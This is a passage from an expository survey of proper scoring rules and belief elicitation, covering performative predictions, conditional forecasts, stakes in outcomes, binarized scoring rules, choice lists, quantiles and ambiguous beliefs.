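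In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem for human experts and AI systems. They prove that every strictly proper rule has cases in which the only self-consistent report is not the best one. If the effect of reports on the event varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad class, the best report is almost never self-consistent, except possibly where some outcome has probability 0 or 1.

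The size of the error depends on how strongly the report influences the event. Let s be the change in the event's probability per unit change in the report. Under the quadratic score, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

q − p = s × (q − 0.5).

If the probability of success is 0.54 + 0.1q, so that 0.6 is again self-consistent, the best report is about 0.61 and the resulting probability is 0.60. A designer can ignore an influence this weak. When s is constant and above one half, the best report is always 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 questions with five outcomes and randomly generated influences, and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best report and the resulting probabilities. However, randomly generated influences are weak evidence of how much real forecasts affect outcomes.

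A different proper rule can reduce the error. For questions with two outcomes and limited influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best report as close as the designer likes to the resulting probability. However, the penalty for a given misreport under these rules varies enormously with the expert's belief. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake when that belief is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of this kind and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

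Oesterheld and colleagues also consider reporters that repeatedly update their forecast, each time taking the outcome probabilities as given. Several training methods for AI systems work this way, and under suitable conditions they settle on self-consistent forecasts. So do prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. Self-consistent forecasts are honest but don't ensure a good outcome. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. A system that keeps updating will settle at 0.1 if it starts a little below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts a little above.

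Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. If officials impose distancing only when the forecast of case numbers is high, and distancing always works, no single forecast can be right, but two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can both be right. The approach works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response.

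Conditional forecasts still give the reporter a reason to lie, as Boeken and colleagues show with a case adapted from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a firm will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast, and their real chances of success are 0.5 and 0.25. Honest forecasts lead the firm to fund the better project, and the reporter's expected quadratic score on it is 0.75. If the reporter forecasts 0.2 for the better project, the firm funds the worse one, and the accurate forecast of 0.25 for that project has an expected score of 0.81. The firm never discovers the lie because it never tries the better project. Boutilier's mayor doesn't face this problem because the chance of rain is the same wherever the town holds the ceremony.

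One solution is to pay the reporter mainly for the success of the chosen project. Boeken and colleagues add a proper score small enough that it cannot outweigh the difference between projects. If the firm pays 1 for a success plus 0.2 times the quadratic score, honest forecasts earn 0.65 on average and the lie earns 0.41. The reporter has a strict incentive to be accurate about the project the firm funds, but the forecast for the other project only has to be low enough not to change the choice.

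Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to stop rewarding predictability. If the designer can observe several outcomes under the same forecast and response, it can estimate (q − p)² directly. With n outcomes, a forecast q and an observed frequency f, the estimate is

(q − f)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

The last term removes the part of the gap due to chance. In the investor example, a report of 1 would have an expected penalty of 0.04 and a report of 0.6 would have none, so 0.6 becomes the best report. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes, so it cannot be used for one-off events.

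### When money is worth more in one outcome

A reporter who can't influence either the decision or the event may still value money differently depending on what happens, which distorts the reported odds. Ordinary investments can cause this. Suppose an analyst has logarithmic utility and will be twice as rich if the project succeeds as if it fails. An extra dollar is then worth half as much after a success, so for a small payment the analyst halves the odds they report, and a belief of 0.75 becomes a report of 0.60. The lower report acts as insurance because it earns more if the project fails. Reducing the payment doesn't remove the distortion, which comes from the analyst's other wealth. A risk-neutral analyst with the same investment would report 0.75.

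Caring about an outcome can shift a report even when the forecaster has no money invested in it. Tsakas notes that Democrats and Republicans often give very different probabilities that a candidate will win, even when they are paid for accuracy. Their beliefs may differ, or they may value winnings more when their candidate wins. Bets alone can't separate these two explanations, so Tsakas only identifies whether a report is too high or too low.

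The test uses something the designer can do that the reporter agrees makes the event more likely, such as donating to the Democratic campaign. After reporting a probability that the Democrat will win, under a proper rule that pays in chances of a fixed prize, the reporter chooses between two coin tosses:

- The risky toss leads to both the prize and the donation, or to neither.
- The hedging toss leads to the prize without the donation, or to the donation without the prize.

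Each toss gives the reporter an even chance of the prize and the campaign an even chance of the donation. They differ only in whether the two come together. Suppose the donation raises the Democrat's chance of winning from p to p′, and the prize is worth v₁ to the reporter if the Democrat wins and v₀ otherwise. The risky toss is then better by

½ (p′ − p)(v₁ − v₀).

The reporter chooses the non-hedging toss exactly when the prize is worth more to them after a Democratic win, and in that case the reported probability is too high. If they choose the hedging toss, the report is too low, and if they are indifferent, it is honest. The designer can't tell from the choice how large the error is. The designer doesn't have to know how much the donation helps, but does need a credible way to influence the event.

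### Questions about a paid task

Researchers often pay people for a task and then ask how well they think they did. Paying for the second answer can distort the first. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who deliberately answers a multiple-choice question wrong. Suppose a correct answer pays $2, and a forecast of whether the answer is correct pays $10 times the quadratic score. A student thinks A and B are equally likely to be correct and knows C is wrong. Answering A and reporting 0.5 earns $8.50 on average, $1 from the answer and $7.50 from the forecast, while answering C and reporting 0 earns a guaranteed $10.

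A different payment removes this incentive. Let X be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The quadratic score can be written as 1 − X² + 2rX − r². The −X² term subtracts 1 from the payment when the answer is correct, but doesn't affect the best report once the student has answered. Without it, the payment is 1 + 2rX − r². The best report is still p, the probability of being correct. The expected payment is now 1 + p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. At the same $10 scale, answering A now earns an average of $13.50 in total, while C still earns $10.

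Pęski and Stewart identify which questions allow a payment of this kind. They assume that the researcher asks for one number and must leave the best choice in the task unchanged, whatever the person believes. Asking for the expected payoff always works, as does asking how much the person would pay to replace their choice with the best one. In multiple-choice tasks that pay only for a correct answer, the probability of being correct is the expected payoff in different units, so asking for it works too, but in many other tasks it doesn't. On a test that pays for each correct answer, a researcher can ask how much someone expects to improve from one part to the next, but can't ask for the probability of scoring above a cutoff without distorting some people's answers.

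Asking more questions can get around these limits. In *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) introduce the counterfactual scoring rule, which scores a person's beliefs about every choice they could have made. In one of their example experiments, people solve problems and choose between payment per correct answer and payment by rank. To learn how likely someone thinks they are to earn at least $20, the researcher asks for that probability under each payment scheme and applies the quadratic score to both answers. The score for the beliefs is then the same whichever scheme the person chooses, so even a small reward for the original task gives them a strict reason to choose the scheme they think is better.

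The counterfactual scoring rule needs one question per possible choice, although Chen and colleagues show that fewer are enough when the answers are closely related. The researcher must also be able to work out what would have happened under each choice. This is easy when everyone's test scores are known, but impossible for a firm that funds one project and never sees how the other would have turned out. The rule also treats the test scores as fixed, so a person could still make their earnings easier to predict under both schemes by deliberately doing badly on the test.

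Paying for both the task and the forecast also lets a risk-averse person use one payment to insure against a low payment from the other. Pęski and Stewart avoid this by assuming that the researcher picks one of the two at random and pays only for that one. Random payment doesn't stop the student from choosing C under the original quadratic score, because it halves both expected payments, so C still has the highest expected total.

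## Paying in chances of winning a prize

A designer who knew exactly how an expert valued money could adjust the payments so that the expert does best by reporting honestly. Suppose the expert's utility is the square root of the payment. If the designer pays $100 times the square of the quadratic score, the square root undoes the square and leaves an ordinary proper score, so this expert will report honestly. Liu and Saona credit the general version of this adjustment to Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010). Under the same payments, though, a risk-neutral expert who believes the probability is 0.8 does best by reporting 1, which earns $80 on average, against $76.32 for reporting 0.8. The designer usually doesn't know which of these two kinds of expert is answering.

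### Why fixed payments reveal so little

*Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) proves that when the report and the outcome completely determine the payment, no single payment formula can elicit a probability from all reporters, whatever their utility function. Schlag and van der Weele's intuition is that the designer doesn't know the reporter's belief or utility function, and has only the outcome to condition the reward on.

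As the distortion formula shows, the best report depends on how much the reporter values extra money on top of each of the two payments. The designer can change the payments to make honesty best for one risk-averse reporter, but honesty will then not be best for reporters whose utility curves by a different amount. Honesty could be best for everyone only if the two payments were equal. But if they were equal at every report, reporters would pick the report that paid most, whatever they believed.

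Liu and Saona's proof for exponential utility shows why a fixed payment can reveal only which outcome the reporter thinks is more likely. They begin with an extremely cautious reporter, who judges a report almost entirely by the smaller of its two payments. If some reports had a better worst payment than others, this reporter would always choose one of those, whatever they believed. So all reports short of complete certainty must share the same worst payment, say $20. The reports that pay $20 if the event doesn't happen must all pay the same amount if it does, because otherwise everyone would choose the most generous one. The same argument applies to the reports that pay $20 if the event happens.

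That leaves at most two pairs of payments. If there is only one, the report doesn't affect the reward. If there are two, the extremely cautious reporter picks the pair that is less likely to pay $20, and so switches pairs at a belief of exactly 0.5. Less cautious reporters will switch at the same belief only if the higher payment is the same in both pairs, say $100. The designer can then only ask which outcome is more likely, and pay $100 if the reporter's choice happens and $20 if it doesn't.

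According to Liu and Saona, Nicolas Lambert reached the same limit in 2011 for much broader classes of reporters. He assumed that each reporter holds a single probability for the event, but did not assume a particular utility function. Lambert also found that the designer can elicit exact probabilities by randomising over fixed prizes.

The rule that still works has only two possible payments, so everyone who prefers $100 to $20 wants the greater chance of $100, however cautious they are. But the reporter can only choose which outcome brings the $100. If a random draw also affects whether the reporter gets the $100, the designer can offer a different pair of chances for every report, one for each outcome, and still have only two payments.

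### From lottery tickets to the binarized scoring rule

In 1961, the statistician Cedric Smith proposed paying experts in lottery tickets. Schlag and van der Weele point out that Smith said he had adapted the idea from Savage's 1954 book, while Savage's 1971 article credited Smith. In that article, Healy recounts, Savage offered two remedies for risk attitudes: paying in probabilities and keeping payments small.

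In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf were the first to use lottery tickets this way in an experiment, which studied bargaining. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, trace the combination with the quadratic score to Allen in 1987 and to McKelvey and Page in 1990. Schlag and van der Weele later extended the method to other quantities. Hossain and Okui (2009) did so independently in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, published as *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013). Their name for the method is still used, and the rule is "binarized" because the reporter either wins the prize or doesn't.

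For a single event and the quadratic score, the procedure has four steps:

1. The reporter gives a probability r.
2. The designer observes whether the event happens and calculates the squared error, (r − x)².
3. A computer draws a number K between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, independently of the report and the event.
4. The reporter wins the prize if the squared error is below K, and otherwise gets nothing.

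The designer never has to convert a score into money, because the score is the reporter's chance of winning the prize. The designer draws a number K uniformly between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if K exceeds the report's squared error. If the reporter says 0.8 and the event happens, the squared error is 0.04, so the reporter has a 96% chance of winning. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.64 and the chance is 36%. In general, a report r wins with probability 1 − (r − x)², which is the quadratic score, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

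A second random number can also replace the squaring. The computer draws two numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the reporter wins unless both numbers are above the report. If it doesn't, the reporter wins unless both are below the report. With a report of 0.8, both numbers are above it 4% of the time and below it 64% of the time, so the chance of winning is again 96% if the event happens and 36% if it doesn't. This version may be easier to explain to someone who has never seen a scoring rule.

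Suppose the prize is $8 and the reporter believes the event has a 0.8 probability of happening. The reporter's overall chance of winning is then 0.8 times the chance of winning if the event happens, plus 0.2 times the chance of winning if it doesn't.

| Report | Chance of $8 if the event happens | Chance of $8 if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
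| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If Q is the overall chance of winning the prize, the reporter's expected utility is Q · u($8) + (1 − Q) · u($0). This rises with Q for anyone who prefers $8 to nothing, so the curvature of u doesn't affect the choice. Under money payments, a report of 0.5 gave the cautious analyst a certain 75. Here it gives a 75% chance of the prize, which is worse than an 84% chance and no safer.

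*Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that any bounded proper score can be used this way. The designer rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1, then pays the larger of two rewards with probability equal to the rescaled score. The logarithmic score doesn't qualify because it falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, so a designer who wants to use it has to forbid extreme reports.

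The same draw can elicit quantities other than probabilities. Hossain and Okui compare K with a measure of error that suits the question, and make K's range wide enough to cover the largest possible error. For a sales forecast, using the squared gap between forecast and actual sales gives the reporter a reason to state the mean of their beliefs, and using the absolute gap gives them a reason to state the median. Schlag and van der Weele also elicit a variance, which requires two independent observations of the same quantity.

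### The cost of a misreport

The overall chance of winning is the expected quadratic score, so a misreport lowers it by the square of the gap between the report and the belief. If someone believes 0.8, reporting 0.7 or 0.9 lowers the chance by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on an $8 prize. Reporting 0.75 lowers it by a quarter of a point, or 2 cents. Someone whose reports differed from their beliefs by 0.1 on each of a hundred questions would win one fewer prize on average.

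The incentive to be roughly right is much stronger. A reporter whose research moves their belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 raises their chance of winning from 75% to 84%, which is worth 72 cents. Rounding the report to the nearest 0.1 then costs them at most 2 cents. The rule gives reporters a reason to think about the question but hardly any reason to get the second decimal place right, so a designer shouldn't read much into the difference between reports of 0.78 and 0.80.

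The expected loss from a misreport grows in proportion to the prize. For a misreport of 0.1 to cost $1 on average, the prize must be $100. Larger money payments could also increase the distortion from risk aversion, but a larger prize doesn't change the best report when forecasters are paid in chances of winning it.

Changing the score helps less, as Healy proves. The slope of the convex curve G at a report equals the difference between the two chances of winning, so it always lies between −1 and 1 and can rise by at most 2 as the report goes from 0 to 1. The faster the slope rises at a point, the more a small misreport there reduces the forecaster's chance of winning. Under the quadratic score, the slope rises at a constant rate, by 2 in total. Under any other score, it must rise more slowly somewhere, and small misreports there reduce the chance of winning by less. The quadratic score's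 weakest incentive to report truthfully is therefore stronger than that of any other rule that rewards forecasts with chances of winning.

A designer who already knows roughly where the belief lies can penalize misreports more heavily by making the chances of winning change only within that range. If the belief is certain to be between 0.4 and 0.6, a misreport within that range can lower the reporter's chance of winning by five times as much as under the quadratic score. A reporter who believes 0.5 and says 0.6 then loses five percentage points instead of one. But every report from 0.6 to 1 brings the same pair of chances, so if the belief is actually 0.8, the designer learns only that it is at least 0.6.

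A misreport that lowers the average chance of winning only slightly can also greatly change the chance under each outcome. Healy gives the example of moving a report from 0.05 to 0.25. The chance of winning falls from 99.75% to 93.75% if the event doesn't happen, and rises from 9.75% to 43.75% if it does. Someone who believes 0.05 and weighs these changes by their probabilities expects to lose 4 percentage points overall. Someone who just compares the changes sees 6 points given up for 34 gained. No proper rule can remove this temptation, because for small moves away from an honest report, the ratio of the gain to the loss must equal the odds against the outcome that brings the gain. For an upward move from a belief of 0.05, that ratio is 19 to 1.

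### What the rule still assumes

The reporter must prefer a greater chance of the prize to a smaller one. This is a weak assumption, but in some models of choice it can fail when the loser gets a consolation prize. Hossain and Okui show that the rule works for reporters who follow prospect theory, the model that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, provided that losing the draw doesn't feel like a gain. Hossain and Okui's formula for the model weights each chance separately, and the weights need not add up to 1. Suppose a reporter has the weighting function from the earlier examples, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65), and values money in proportion to its amount. A 99% chance of $8 with $7 for losing is worth $8.08 to them, more than a certain $8. This can't happen under Kahneman and Tversky's own formula for gambles that can only bring gains, or under later versions of prospect theory.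 Paying the loser nothing avoids the problem.

The prize must also be worth the same to the reporter whether or not the event happens. If $8 is worth only half as much to the reporter when the event happens, a belief of 0.8 produces a report of 0.67, as it does under money payments. Paying in chances removes the effect of risk aversion on the payment itself, but a risk-averse analyst who has invested in the project will still distort the report. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation and cite a 1995 result by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can elicit the probability from a reporter with a stake in the event unless the designer knows the reporter's utility function completely.

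The assumption most open to doubt is reduction. A report of 0.8 gives the reporter a two-stage lottery. The event determines whether their chance of winning is 96% or 36%, and then a draw determines whether they win. The proof requires a reporter whose belief is 0.8 to weight the designer's announced chances by that belief and treat the whole thing as a single lottery with an 84% chance of winning.

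Harrison and colleagues show that when reduction holds, probability weighting doesn't distort the report, as long as the reporter gives more weight to larger chances. A reporter who reduces first and weights afterwards values each report at w(Q), and the report with the largest Q also has the largest w(Q). Under money payments, a reporter with the weighting function above and linear utility reported 0.64 for a belief of 0.75. Paid in chances, the same reporter would report 0.75 if they reduce.

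Paying in chances of winning a prize fails to elicit the reporter's true belief if they weight the event before considering the second lottery. Someone who applies the same weighting function to the event, but takes the announced chances at face value, gives a belief of 0.8 a weight of 0.69. They then report 0.69, because that is the best report for someone who believes 0.69. This error doesn't depend on their attitude to money, so changing the prize won't help.

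It can also fail because the reporter treats chances of winning as if they were money. They may see a 96% chance as a good result and a 36% chance as a bad one and, if they are cautious, want to narrow the gap. For example, someone who values each announced chance by its square root will report 0.74 when they believe 0.8. Every distortion that risk aversion causes under money payments can return this way.

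Someone might also refuse to multiply the two numbers because they trust one less than the other. The announced chances come from a device with known odds, while the probability of the event is the reporter's own judgement, in which they may have little confidence. A reporter who considers a range of probabilities reasonable, and judges each report by the least favourable of them, will still move towards 0.5, as under money payments. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, they will report exactly 0.5, because that gives them a 75% chance of winning whether or not the event happens, so they don't have to rely on a vague judgement. Such a reporter understands the rule but has no single probability to report. Others may have one but never do the multiplication. Healy describes the experimental evidence on whether people multiply probabilities in this way as mostly negative, though more favourable for scoring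 rules.

A report that looks honest doesn't show whether the reporter reduces. Healy defines a person's belief as 0.6 when they are indifferent between winning $8 if the event happens and having a known 60% chance of winning $8. A reporter with that belief who reduces will report 0.6 under every version of the rule, including versions that rescale the chances of winning or raise them for one outcome. Healy proves that a reporter who doesn't reduce will give a false report under at least one of these versions. In his example, the same person reports 0.6 under one version and 0.85 under another. He also shows that the designer can avoid relying on reduction by asking the reporter to make a list of separate choices between bets and paying out on one of them.

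## Asking for choices between bets

Under the binarized rule, a report gives the reporter one chance of winning if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and the reporter has to average the two to see that an honest report gives the best overall chance. A choice list removes the need to average. The reporter compares a bet on the event with one known chance of winning at a time, and the designer pays out on one of the comparisons.

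### The choice list

With a prize of $8, the list has a hundred rows:

| Row | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 if the event happens | $8 with a 1% chance |
| 2 | $8 if the event happens | $8 with a 2% chance |
| … | … | … |
| 60 | $8 if the event happens | $8 with a 60% chance |
| 61 | $8 if the event happens | $8 with a 61% chance |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | $8 if the event happens | $8 for certain |

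The reporter chooses A or B on every row. The designer then draws one row at random and pays whichever option the reporter chose there. Nearly everyone will prefer A at the top and B at the bottom, so the reporter can name the last row on which they prefer A, and the designer fills in the other choices. A reporter who believes the event has a probability of 0.6 will name row 60, where the two options are equally good.

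Suppose this reporter names row 80 instead. Nothing changes on rows 1 to 60 or 81 to 100. On rows 61 to 80, the reporter keeps a bet they think has a 60% chance of winning, when they could have had a known chance of 61% to 80%. If they name row 45, they give up the bet on rows 46 to 59 for a known chance of less than 60%. A false switching point leaves the reporter with a worse option on some rows and never improves their option on the others.

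Honesty is therefore best for any reporter who respects statewise dominance, meaning that they never choose an option that is worse for some draws of the row and better for none. This holds whatever the curvature of the reporter's utility and whatever the chance of drawing each row, as long as every row has some chance. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, gives the proof for any set of two-way choices from which the designer pays one. He suggests telling reporters that if they lie about where they would switch, they may end up with an option they like less. The designer must observe the event and prove to the reporter what happened before paying. Healy knows of no method that makes honesty strictly best for events that nobody can verify.

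Economists invented this method several times. Healy finds it in Savage's 1954 book, which also mentions paying for one randomly chosen question. He credits David Grether (1981) with first using it to elicit beliefs, and lists Charles Holt (1986) and Edi Karni (2009) among those who rediscovered it. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* traces it to work before Grether's, citing Smith's 1961 paper and a 1973 experiment by Ducharme and Donnell, and notes that the method still has no consistent name.

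Karni's version, in *A Mechanism for Eliciting Probabilities*, is equivalent to a choice list with infinitely many rows, but the reporter doesn't see the rows. The reporter states a probability q, and the designer draws a number k between 0 and 1. If k is below q, the reporter gets the bet on the event. Otherwise they get a lottery that pays the prize with probability k. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that Karni assumed only that the reporter holds a single probability for the event, treats it as they would a known chance, and prefers a greater chance of the larger reward. Holt and Smith (2016), in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu That Is Invariant*, returned to visible choices, using a two-stage menu to find the exact point of indifference.

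### The scoring rule behind the list

Let the reporter name the switching point q, written as a probability, and let p be their belief. With chance q, the designer draws a row on which the reporter chose the bet, which wins with probability p. With chance 1 − q, the designer draws a later row, where the known chances run evenly from q to 1 and average (q + 1)/2. The overall chance of winning is

qp + (1 − q)(q + 1)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (q − p)²/2.

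Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. The choice list is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule whose scores are chances of winning a prize. Healy derives the formula in the opposite direction, starting with the rule whose convex curve is G(p) = (1 + p²)/2 and rearranging its chances of winning into the rows of a list.

A reporter who names 0.6 has a 92% chance of winning the prize if the event happens and a 32% chance if it doesn't. In general, the chance of winning is half the quadratic score, plus 0.5 if the event happens. A misreport therefore reduces expected winnings by half as much as it would under the binarized quadratic rule with the same prize. A reporter who believes 0.6 but names 0.7 lowers their chance of winning by half a percentage point, which loses them 4 cents on average if the prize is $8.

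The extra half matters when the reporter can influence the event. With a list, someone who reports 0.6 is 60 percentage points more likely to win if the event happens than if it doesn't, because the difference equals the report. Under the binarized quadratic rule, the same report makes a difference of only 20 points. An analyst who can help or hinder a project therefore has a much stronger reason to help it under a list about the project's success than under the quadratic rule, and a list about its failure would give the analyst a reason to sabotage it.

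A designer who knows roughly where the belief lies can draw some rows more often than others. Healy shows that every proper rule that a designer can turn into a list of this kind corresponds to a choice of how often to draw each row. The curvature of G at each probability is how densely the designer draws rows there. Suppose the designer draws from rows 41 to 60 nine times out of ten. Within that range, a misreport of 0.1 lowers the reporter's chance of winning by 2.25 percentage points, instead of 0.5 when all rows are equally likely. Outside it, the reduction is only about 0.06 points, but a reporter who believes 0.8 still does best by naming 0.8. Healy still recommends equal chances in practice, because they are easier to explain and leave the reporter believing that any row might count.

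### Why the list needs weaker assumptions

The list is also a scoring rule paid in chances, but it requires less of the reporter than the binarized rule because there are two ways to reach the same honest answer. A reporter who reduces compound lotteries will work out the overall chance of winning and find that it is highest at q = p. A reporter who doesn't can take the rows one at a time, and will also switch at p.

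Suppose a reporter believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening. They apply the weighting function w from earlier sections to every chance, whether it comes from an event or a lottery, and never multiply two chances together. On each row of the list, they compare w(0.8) with w(k), so the weighting cancels out and they switch at k = 0.8. Under the binarized quadratic rule, they weight the event and separately weight each of the announced chances of winning, and their best report is about 0.91.

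According to Healy, all rescaled versions of the binarized quadratic rule elicit truthful reports if and only if the reporter reduces compound lotteries. A reporter who does so also respects statewise dominance, which is enough for the list to elicit truthful reports, whatever the probability of drawing each row. The list therefore works for every reporter for whom all versions of the binarized rule work, and for some others too.

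Ishai (2025) reports in *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* that, for several known lists, no method can elicit the same information under weaker assumptions. An earlier version of the work names two such lists. One is the list above, which Ishai calls probability matching, and the other uses exchangeable events. Ishai also finds that, under broad conditions, lists need assumptions that are equivalent to or weaker than those of scoring rules that elicit the same information.

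Two events are exchangeable for a reporter who doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them. Suppose each row of a list offers a choice between $8 if tomorrow's high is below some temperature and $8 if it isn't, and the temperature rises from row to row. If the reporter is indifferent at 18 degrees, they consider the two events equally likely, so each has a probability of one half. Splitting the lower half in the same way finds the temperature with a quarter of the probability below it. Neither option has known odds, so a general dislike of unknown odds affects both. In an experiment, *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* found that the method avoided distortions from how people feel about a particular source of uncertainty, but the results also raised doubts about the assumption that the probabilities of the two halves add up to 1.

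Ishai's theorem is about minimal assumptions, which needn't be small ones or true ones. For the ordinary list, two of them deserve particular suspicion.

The reporter has to treat each row as a separate choice. Healy warns that people may instead see a long list on one screen as a single large decision, and some experimental evidence supports this.

The prize must also be worth the same whether or not the event happens. Tsakas notes that all ordinary choice data require this assumption. Option A pays only when the event happens, while option B can pay either way. Experimenters often use this method to ask people how likely they are to place in the top half on a test. Anyone who enjoys winning on their own merits will keep choosing option A for too long and will look overconfident.

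### Which quantities to ask for

Many forecasts concern a number instead of an event. Suppose a shop stocks 100 coats and asks its buyer how many will sell. The buyer thinks 20 will sell with probability 0.40, 40 with probability 0.25, or 100 with probability 0.35. The most likely value (the mode) is 20, the median is 40, and the mean is 53. All three are reasonable summaries, but the buyer has to do something different to arrive at each one.

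Asking for the mode requires the least of the buyer, who only has to know which value is most likely. The shop pays $8 if the buyer's guess is exactly right. If the quantity can take many values, the shop can instead pay for any guess within a fixed distance of the outcome, which elicits the centre of the most likely interval extending that distance on each side. A small change in the buyer's beliefs can move the mode a long way. If the buyer moved 0.03 of probability from 20 to 100, the honest answer would jump from 20 to 100.

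To elicit the median, the shop gives the buyer a list of choices. On row m, the buyer chooses between a bet that pays $8 if at least m coats sell and a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $8. The buyer will prefer the bet up to row 40 and the lottery after that, so the median is 40. The shop can elicit any other quantile by changing the 50%. With a 10% chance, for example, the buyer switches at the number that sales have a 10% chance of reaching. For a 95% interval, Healy suggests eliciting the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles separately and paying for one of them at random.

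A list for the mean looks almost identical, but it requires reduction again. Option A gives the buyer a chance of $8 equal to the percentage of coats sold, and option B gives an m% chance. To find the switching point, the buyer has to combine chances of 20%, 40% and 100% into a single chance of 53%. The reporter who weights every chance with the function above and never multiplies would answer about 63, but would correctly answer 20 and 40 on the other two questions.

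Healy advises designers not to elicit the mean, on the grounds that people don't have it in their heads and would have to calculate it. A designer who needs the mean can calculate it from quantiles. Leo and Stelnicki (2025), in *Eliciting subjective real-valued beliefs*, use lists to elicit several quantiles and then fill in the rest of the distribution. They show that the filled-in distribution that adds the least information is piecewise linear, meaning that it spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles. If the buyer put the quartiles at 20, 40 and 80 coats, each quarter of the probability would average the midpoint of its interval, and the estimated mean would be (10 + 30 + 60 + 90)/4 = 47.5 coats.

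The variance is harder to elicit than the mean, because no strictly proper rule can elicit it with a single report. Healy presents a 2008 theorem by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham that explains why. A statistic can be elicited this way only if, whenever two beliefs give it the same value, any mixture of them does too. Certainty of 0 sales and certainty of 100 both give a variance of zero, but an even mixture of the two gives a variance of 2,500.

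The wording of a question can also determine whether a respondent has to report a single probability or summarize a distribution. If a bank asks what share of its borrowers will default, the respondent's belief is a distribution over possible shares, and the bank has to decide which summary of it to request. Healy recommends asking instead whether one borrower drawn at random will default, because the answer is a single probability that an ordinary choice list can elicit. If the bank needs the distribution, it can divide the possible shares into ranges, elicit the probability of each range with a choice list, and pay for one of the lists at random.

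### When the answers don't add up to 1

A choice list measures a matching probability, which is the known chance that the reporter considers exactly as good as the bet. This equals the reporter's belief if they hold a single probability and treat it like a known chance. But many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

Suppose a reporter thinks a project's chance of success is between 0.40 and 0.55, and judges every bet by the least favourable probability in that range. They switch at 0.40 on a list about success and at 0.45 on a list about failure, whose probability runs from 0.45 to 0.60, so the two answers add up to 0.85. A designer who used only the first list would conclude that the reporter gives failure a 0.60 chance, even though the reporter wouldn't swap a known 46% chance for a bet on failure.

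A simple check is to run one list of choices on the event and another on its complement, then add the two answers. If the respondent has a single probability for the event and treats it like a known chance, the answers sum to 1, apart from rounding and mistakes. The designer must not force them to sum to 1, as some survey software does, because that would hide the shortfall the check is meant to detect.

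A standard model shows what the shortfall can and can't reveal. Bose and Daripa (2016), in *Eliciting Ambiguous Beliefs Under α-Maxmin Preference*, consider reporters who have a range of probabilities from l to h, and who give weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. Their matching probabilities are

- αl + (1 − α)h for the event, and
- α(1 − h) + (1 − α)(1 − l) for its complement.

The sum is 1 − (2α − 1)(h − l). The reporter above has α = 1 and a range 0.15 wide, which gives 0.85. But a reporter with α = 0.75 and a range from 0.325 to 0.625 gives the same two answers. The amount by which the sum falls short of 1 therefore depends on both how vague the belief is and how much the reporter minds that vagueness. The midpoint of the range is easier to recover. Averaging the first answer with 1 minus the second cancels α and gives (0.40 + 0.55)/2 = 0.475 for both reporters.

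A reporter whose switching points add up to less than 1 may still have a single belief rather than a range. For example, someone who believes the event has a 0.8 chance, and who applies the weighting function to events but takes announced chances at face value, switches at 0.686 for the event and 0.256 for its complement, which add up to 0.94.

A sum of 1 does not prove that the answers match the reporter's beliefs, either. With α = 0.5, optimism and pessimism cancel, so the answers always add up to 1, however wide the range. The check also misses outside stakes. If the prize is worth twice as much when the event happens, a belief of 0.6 gives switching points of 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1 even though the report is 0.15 too high. So the check is useful for detecting attitudes to unknown odds, but a designer who suspects an outside stake needs a different test, such as the pair of coin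 tosses that Tsakas proposed.

### Asking for the whole range

If the reporter really does have a range in mind, the designer may want to know both ends of it. Someone deciding whether to commission more research would treat a range of 0.40 to 0.55 differently from a confident 0.475. For a reporter who judges bets purely by the worst case, Bose and Daripa's mechanism comes down to running both lists at once:

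1. The reporter states the lowest and highest probabilities they consider possible.
2. The designer tosses a coin to choose between the event and its complement, and draws a number k between 0 and 1.
3. If the coin picks the event, the reporter gets a lottery with chance k when k is at least the lowest probability they stated. Otherwise they get the bet on the event.
4. If the coin picks the complement, the reporter gets the lottery when k is at least 1 minus the highest probability they stated. Otherwise they get the bet on the complement.

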